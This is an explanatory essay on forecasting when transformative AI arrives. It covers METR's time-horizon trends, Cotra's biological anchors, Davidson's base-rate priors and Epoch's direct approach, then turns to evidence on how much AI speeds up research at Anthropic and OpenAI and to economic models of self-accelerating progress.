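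On open-ended work, an AI's progress can also stall long before people would stop making gains. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. It estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour per 1% gain on this task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models achieved gains of 1% and 1.5%, and that human labour became better value at a budget no higher than $3,300.

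Witkin also criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. If the timed workers were all ten times slower than specialists who know the project, every horizon would be ten times too long. Correcting this would delay the extrapolated dates by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate, but leave the growth rate unchanged. An error that grew with the length of the task would be worse, because it would make progress look faster than it is.

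### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam accepts that METR's figures may be right for METR's tasks, but he argued in November 2026 that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real AI research. He said this matters because forecasts of imminent superintelligence depend on AI doing that research.

From OpenAI's and Google's published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks set by the companies' own staff, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the raw data imply because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He then uses ECI scores to estimate the horizon the same companies' models would have on METR's tasks. This gives about 6 hours for Google, 41 times his real-work estimate, and about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times his real-work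 estimate. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

METR had expected some gap, because the workers it timed were skilled programmers who were new to the code, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applied here, the remaining gaps would be only about three or four times, equivalent to seven or eight months at a four-month doubling time. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months. A constant gap would therefore delay the milestones but not rule them out.

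More importantly, Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success lengthened far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. If AI performance on real work improves on a slower exponential, the delay will keep getting longer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check over a slightly longer period. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's curve gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 17. A curve fitted to two points is uncertain, especially at 80%, which lies well outside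 the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that the slow growth Naam found mostly reflects reliability, because agents became much better at long tasks but remained nearly as likely to fail at short ones.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have delegated different tasks as the models improved. If they began to delegate harder work, measured success would rise more slowly than ability. The mix of tasks strongly affects the overall success rate, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

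Success on the work researchers delegate to AI is more relevant than METR's benchmark to predicting when AI will take over research. But the benchmark is better for comparing successive models, because its tasks change less often. Naam's comparison also leaves out most of what is happening at Anthropic, which has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

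## Estimates from computing power and from base rates

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based her benchmark for very capable AI on brains rather than test scores, because brains show that general intelligence is possible. She estimated how much computation it took to produce a brain and when an AI developer could afford that much. Her *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) became one of the most influential forecasts in the field. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster.

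Her colleague Tom Davidson used a simpler method in 2021. He asked what the long history of failed attempts implies about the next few years, without comparing brains and machines.

### From a brain to a training run

Training computation is the number of basic arithmetic operations computers perform while a model learns. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations.

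Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, 10^16, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. She then estimated the model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Typical networks performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input, and she expected a model working at human speed to process between one input every ten seconds and ten a second. These figures implied between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

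The training requirement follows from three quantities:

training operations = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires, and grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8.

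H was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets useful feedback almost at once. A customer service model might need a few minutes, the length of a call, though she thought much less would be enough because most replies depend only on what the caller has just said. A model that must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do might need feedback over years, because evolution shaped that ability over whole generations. METR's time horizon is a different measure, which describes the tasks a finished model can complete.

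To work through one case, take horizons between 10^6 and 10^9 subjective seconds. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, or one year. A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median for D as 22 trillion:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^36

Cotra's published figure for this case is about 10^37, some hundred trillion times what GPT-3 took.

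### Six guesses at the requirement

The long-horizon case is one of six "anchors", each a different estimate of the computation needed to train a very capable AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists each anchor's median and the weight Cotra gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
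| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

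The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Some of these figures include large adjustments. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations per second, the brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. Cotra's median for the lifetime estimate is ten thousand times higher, because engineers' first versions of things are usually less efficient than nature's, and because a requirement near 10^24 would have made it quite likely that existing systems were already transformative. For evolution, she assumed about 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

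### When a developer could afford it

In the second half of the report, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

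By Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, so the long-horizon anchor would have cost $10^20, far more than the world economy produces in a year. If both 2.5-year trends continue uninterrupted, each will halve the cost 14 times by 2055, reducing it by a factor of 2^28 to about $370 billion. An economy of $40 trillion could just pay for that under the 1% ceiling, so this anchor gives a date of about 2055. The calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which would make the date later.

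She averaged over all the anchors and estimated an 8% chance that a developer could afford to train transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The model left out wars, regulation and anything else that might halt research, so its dates apply only if none of these intervenes.

By 2022 Cotra had moved her personal median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was that she now required less of the system. She had pictured one that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since that would speed up the development of everything else. Such a system also wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the shorter horizons more plausible. She also found that her 2020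 estimate of operations per dollar had been almost ten times too low. Correcting that alone brings the worked example forward by about four years.

### Whether brains are the right yardstick

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk since the 2000s, rejected the whole comparison. He argued that evolution and laboratory research produce intelligence in such different ways that the computation used by one can't tell us how much the other needs. He also expected researchers to find a new kind of method, which a forecast based on steady algorithmic improvement would miss. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the exchange.

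Cotra had partly anticipated this. She wrote that her model probably understates the chance of transformative AI in the long run, because researchers will find routes other than scaling up the systems of 2020, and overstates it in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended her in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that most of the criticism attacks assumptions the report explicitly does not make. He summarised his own reading of the method in the title of another post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

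This defence makes the estimate less informative. Training one enormous model by brute force is an inefficient way to get AI, so the date when someone could afford it is a loose upper limit on when AI will arrive. An upper limit of 2050 is compatible with arrival in 2030, and the forecasting model can't be used to estimate how much sooner a better method might appear.

Under the brain analogy, the same discovery can also support either later or earlier dates. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" study found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, not with their 0.8 power. One of Cotra's readers put the best ratio at about 30 pieces of text per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 400 times the data in the worked example, which adds about a decade. But another reader pointed out that animals cannot double their experience without living longer,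 so they may have evolved larger brains than they would need with more data. If so, a smaller model trained on more data could match a person, which would make the date earlier. Cotra fixed the size of the model first and so treated the finding as a reason for later dates.

### A few choices that move the date

Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the median date for transformative AI is 2090 with conservative inputs and 2040 with aggressive ones, and that the chance of it arriving by 2036 ranges from 2% to 45%. All three versions use the same framework, so the fifty-year difference comes entirely from judgement about the inputs.

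Errors in the growth rate matter more than errors in the computing requirement, even though the requirement looks like the weakest input because the anchors together span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra's three trends multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year in effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. At that rate, overestimating the requirement tenfold delays the forecast date by only two and a half years, while a mistaken growth rate changes every date in the model.

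*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra nonetheless spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Cotra acknowledged this, and wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* reran the model with other inputs and found 2025–2040 the most likely period. He also criticised the model for using single values for the growth rates, which made it look more certain than it was.

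### What happened to computing and efficiency

According to recent measurements, effective computation has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which uses Epoch AI's figures. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective computation has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's assumption at 3.6, while her trends after 2025 imply 2.5, but both figures are far too low.

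She came close on spending and prices. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, expecting about 30% a year. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached. Even without that adjustment, halving every 16 months would have meant an improvement of only about 70% a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates for language models, with halving times of 6, 7.5 and 8 months, although the 6-month figure is a guess by Amodei.

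The table below is a simplified version of Cotra's calculation. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 and extends each growth rate without a ceiling.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2066 | 2037 |

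Adding up the weights from the top of the table, the total reaches half within the medium-horizon anchor, which explains why the slow column agrees closely with Cotra's median. At the faster rate, the same anchor gives 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

The faster dates depend heavily on the efficiency estimates, which describe how little computation a developer now needs to match performance that some language model has already reached. Cotra's doubt still applies, since a technique that reduces the computation needed for text prediction might do less for a system that has to run a laboratory. The lifetime anchor also deserves little weight now, because effective computation passed it around 2025 and the economy is not growing ten times faster.

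### Counting years of failure

Davidson's method treats each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and it needs no estimate of computation. Each failure lowers the estimated chance for the next year. If the estimated chance for the first year was *p*, then after *n* failed years the estimated chance for the next year is 1 / (1/*p* + *n*).

Let *p* be 1/300, and count 70 failures since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The chance of success next year is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. The chance that the following year fails too is 370/371, and so on. When ten such fractions are multiplied, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or 2.6%. In general, for *m* years ahead:

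P(AGI within m years) = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Davidson called his starting estimates "semi-informative priors" because they use some evidence, such as how often ambitious research goals succeed, but ignore how capable AI has become. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such problems sets *p* at 1/2, which gives 12% for the next decade. But it also implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving in the field's first year. Setting *p* at 1/100 gives 5.6%, and 1/1,000 gives 0.9%. The seventy failures make little difference when *p* is small. Without them, the 2.6% would be 3.2%.

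The choice of what to count as a trial matters more. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI researchers has grown by 10% a year since 1956 and keeps growing at that rate. The next decade will then contain about 1.6 times as much research as the previous seventy years combined. If a trial is the average amount of research done per year over those seventy years, the decade contains 112 trials instead of 10. With *p* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI in that decade rises to 23%.

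Making the unit smaller raises the estimate further. If a trial is the amount of research done in 1956, the same formula gives 61%. With that unit, the formula also implies that AGI had a 96% chance of arriving before now, so the choice was far too optimistic from the start. Anyone who changes the unit has to reconsider *p* as well.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the largest training run can also count as a trial. Suppose there have been 20 such increases since 1956, and that the first had a 1/100 chance of producing AGI. If computing power grows 3.6 times a year, the next decade would bring 5.6 more tenfold increases and a 4.5% chance of AGI.

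All these figures are starting points, which a forecaster must update with what she knows about current systems. A low base rate means only that she needs strong evidence to predict an early date. For example, suppose AI like today's were twenty times as likely to exist if AGI is less than ten years away as it would be if AGI is further off. The 2.6% estimate would then rise to 35%. The factor of twenty is invented, and people who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about how large it should be.

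### Predicting text as a measure of ability

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" that bases its estimate on a measured property of language models rather than on the brain. As training computation increases, a model's errors in predicting text shrink along a fairly regular curve. Some error will always remain, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The amount of error above that minimum determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's.

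If each token (a word or part of one) gives the judge an average of *e* units of evidence, measured in natural logarithms, she needs about ln(10)/*e* tokens to reach odds of ten to one. If *e* is 0.01, she needs 230 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. If *e* is 0.0001, she needs 23,000, more than most scientific papers contain. A model that can write whole papers indistinguishable from those of real scientists, including the results, can presumably do much of the scientists' work. Epoch AI uses the error curve to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model, then projects when a developer could afford it, much as Cotra did.

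The computation required rises steeply with the length of the text. If the excess error falls with the 0.15 power of computation, an illustrative value, text that passes for ten times as long takes nearly five million times as much computation. An estimate for long documents therefore extends the curve far beyond any model yet trained, so a small error in the exponent changes the estimate by orders of magnitude.

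The direct approach avoids guessing how brains compare with machines, but it requires a guess about how imitating text relates to doing the work. Most jobs don't require perfect imitation. An AI scientist could be useful even if nobody would mistake its writing for a person's, so the result is an upper limit, like Cotra's. But published papers contain little of the trial and error behind them, and models now learn many skills through reinforcement learning, which the curve for text prediction does not describe.

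### If growth in computing slows

None of the sources of growth in training computation can continue at this pace forever. Spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, and Cotra argued in 2022 that a boom which failed to produce transformative AI would become hard to sustain once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. Developers cannot keep lengthening their runs either, because a model that takes years to train will be out of date when it is finished. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that growth in computation would begin to slow around 2029.

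If spending and run length stopped growing in 2030 but prices kept improving 1.3 times a year and algorithms 3 times, effective computation would still quadruple annually. The medium-horizon anchor's date would move from 2031 to 2032, and the long-horizon anchor's from 2034 to 2036. But algorithmic progress might slow too. Researchers test ideas by training models, and one of Cotra's readers argued that computation limits this work more than human labour does. If algorithmic progress also fell to 1.3 times a year, the medium-horizon date would move to 2035, the long-horizon date to 2045 and the evolution date to 2062.

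A slowdown therefore makes a big difference only if the requirement is too high to meet by 2030. In her 2022 forecast, for example, Cotra gave transformative AI nearly a 4% chance per year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year in the 2040s, by which time she expected the spending boom to be fading. Some readers thought the drop was too abrupt, because nobody can know so precisely when growth will slow.

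Base-rate estimates respond in the same way if trials are defined by growth in computation. If training runs grew by only 1.4 times a year, the coming decade would bring 1.5 tenfold increases in computation instead of 5.6, and the illustrative 4.5% chance of AGI would fall to 1.2%. Davidson's calendar-year version would not change, because each year is one trial whether or not computing power grows.

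## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Nearly half of the recent growth in effective computation comes from better algorithms, which people find through research. If AI speeds up that research, models could keep improving quickly even after spending on chips levels off. Most frontier research happens inside AI companies, so most measurements of its speed come from the companies or rely on data they chose to share.

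| Measure | Figure | Who produced it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | METR did the calculation but did not test the unreleased models |
| Overall pace of improvement at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | METR's judgement | METR saw the evidence, but Anthropic redacted much of it |
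| Share of that acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's guess | As above |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff using AI | About 12 times | Staff polls | METR gives the polls little weight |
| Code merged at Anthropic | 8 times the earlier amount | Anthropic | METR had access to internal code counts |
| Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic | Self-assessed |
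| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October 2026 | OpenAI | Self-assessed |
| Effect of AI on experienced programmers in early 2025 | 19% slower | METR's randomised trial | An outside measurement |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the Anthropic assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi, the blogger behind thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could examine, which included benchmark scores for internal models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training computation, headcount, code counts and spending on AI agents.

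The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the models itself. METR also learned when most employees gained access to each model. A model that Anthropic never released can speed up research from the day most employees gain access, and outsiders who follow only public launches will miss it.

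METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, one year brings as much progress as almost two years did before.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

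Bot Mutiny reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from every developer. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparisons by benchmark score misleading. The first explanation would cast doubt on the 1.9, and the second on the 1.4.

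The figures give some support to Zvi's argument that the unreleased models rule out a single jump. A jump worth six months of progress would double the measured rate over six months but raise it only 1.5 times over a year, because ordinary progress would dilute it. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. This increase favours a lasting change over a single jump, although a second jump could have had the same effect.

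METR based its broader conclusion on its staff's judgement of all the evidence. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

AECI measures well-specified work that someone can check easily, and METR does not know how far the gains extend to open-ended research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that the estimate could also be too high if Anthropic fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks or if its earlier progress was unusually slow. The estimate could instead be too low, since some growth rates have risen further recently and AECI has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

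### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR considered a large acceleration surprising in principle, because improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so a company usually needs much more of something, such as computing power or staff, to speed up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation. Brinsa reports that one interviewee told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor.

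METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes notes, however, that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not its share of the research. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the added help from AI, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. That multiplier would be about 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. Anthropic's researchers already used some AI at the start of the period, so the speedup compared with having no AI at all would be larger.

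For now AI mostly assists people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon make important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, computation or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on that finding.

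### Evidence that readers cannot examine

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what had been removed. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

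KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement by McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a road map" for going faster. That is a plausible reason to keep a training technique secret, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from repeating the analysis with different assumptions. This is a serious loss because the benchmark estimate changes so much when the assumptions change.

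Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

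METR does not seem to have been looking for this result, since Zvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Researchers who change their minds after seeing private data are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted, but they can still misread the data.

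Outside access to the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report revealed details missing from the public one. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that assessment, because its best models were reaching the top scores on its tests. The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa recounts that it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

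"Not yet twice as fast" was consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have pictured a smaller number. KSL reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the later assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

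### Why a twelvefold gain at a desk is not a twelvefold gain for the company

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They answered informal Slack polls by clicking emoji. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

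Even if every answer was accurate, the company would speed up much less than its staff. Suppose an experiment takes 20 working days. Staff spend 11 of them writing code and studying results, and then wait 9 days for a training run. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their 11 days shrink to just under one, but the training run still takes 9. The experiment now takes 9.9 days, so it is only about twice as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor of *s*:

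overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, *p* is 0.55 and *s* is 12, which makes the experiment 2.02 times as fast. At the sixfold gain that staff had reported earlier, it would have been 1.85 times as fast. Doubling the staff's gain from sixfold to twelvefold therefore speeds up the experiment by only 9%, and even infinitely fast staff could not make it more than about 2.2 times as fast. These invented figures show that a twelvefold answer in a poll and METR's twofold estimate for the company can both be true.

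Staff can avoid some of the waiting by running several experiments at once if the company has spare chips. AI might also help them choose better experiments or get the same information from shorter ones. The formula treats the bottleneck as fixed, so it could underestimate the gain.

The extra experiments that AI makes possible may be worth less than the ones researchers were already running. A researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that would take a day or two to implement and now try far more of them. Suppose a team once had time for only its 10 best ideas, each with a 20% chance of working, and can now try 90 more with a 2% chance each. It runs ten times as many experiments, but the expected number of successes rises only from 2 to 3.8.

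Survey respondents seem to distinguish speed from value when asked about both. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of 3 times from AI tools, but the value of people's work showed a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gave reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

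Anthropic's claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive is hard to assess for the same reason. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding interpretation, under which Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay describes this as very unlikely, but says that if it were true, very capable AI should be expected much sooner.

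Anthropic also used a staff survey to support the safety conclusion in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey, which asked about model use, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and thought that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

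People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. METR's Joel Becker and colleagues ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints their summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a popular code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

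The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence than a poll, because whether developers used AI did not depend on how hard the task was. But the sample was small, and people who know a project well have the least to gain from an assistant that doesn't know it. The tools are also long out of date, so we can infer almost nothing from the 19% about the speed of research in late 2026. The trial is still relevant to the Slack polls because it shows that users can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

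METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and changed its design in February 2026. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's explanation that AI probably sped developers up more by then than in early 2025, but that selection effects made its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. For example, if the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it, they drop out and the measured gain is too small. It gets harder to find a fair comparison group as the tools become more useful.

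### Counting code

Counts of merged code don't rely on people's perceptions of their own productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic that coding agents alone have more than doubled its researchers' total output under all of his economic models. He says this is his own opinion, which others at METR dispute, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

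A simple model shows how coding can matter this much even though it is only part of research. Suppose coding and other research work are equally important, and research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, then produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output only doubles. Kwa assumes that the quality and wordiness of the code have not changed, which is a natural reason to doubt his conclusion.

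A reader of Kwa's note considered a strict bottleneck, in which every unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If that other work originally took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the new code adds little. Another reader described the second possibility in product development, where the team tests more ideas with less effort but finds good ones about as often as before.

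### Automation scores and delegated tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors they made in judging what counts as leading could distort the trend.

This share of work has risen fast, but it doesn't measure the rate of progress. If the 26% were a share of staff time and Claude's part took no human time, researchers would get through their work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from AI assistance with the other 74%. The index is compatible with METR's finding that AI mainly assists people, because Claude could lead many routine projects without making the most important contributions.

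OpenAI's data on delegated tasks come closer to measuring time saved. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it and checking the result takes half an hour. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks of about this length. At that rate, she would expect to spend 2.8 hours per task, because the agent would usually fail and she would then have to do the work herself. At the 46% success rate in October, she would expect to spend 2.1 hours, making her about 1.4 times as fast as she would be alone. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still save time, but only when checking is quick, and checking is usually harder in open-ended research.

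OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. This rating is the company's own judgement of what the model can do, and it does not measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that Anthropic would release its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", along with its position under its safety policy. That analysis could settle some of the disagreement about hiring, earlier growth and AI's share of the gain. Outsiders will probably not be able to check it in full, because McCandlish also said that Anthropic was right not to share exactly what is driving the speed-up.

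## Models of self-accelerating AI progress

The argument that AI progress could accelerate itself goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

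AI that designs better AI would not necessarily cause an explosion in capabilities, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Every machine could design a better successor, but if each improvement took longer to find than the one before, progress could continue without exploding.

Whether it explodes depends on a number that economists call r. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and r is the number of times it doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Suppose AI does all the research. After one doubling, the same chips supply twice as much research per month, so:

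time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1, the growing difficulty and the growing effort cancel out and efficiency doubles at a steady pace. Progress speeds up if r is higher and slows down if it is lower. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take three months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 3.6 months | 3 months | 2.7 months |
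| Tenth doubling | 14 months | 3 months | 1.1 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 74 months | 30 months | 19 months |
| Total for twenty doublings | 41 years | 5 years | 25 months |

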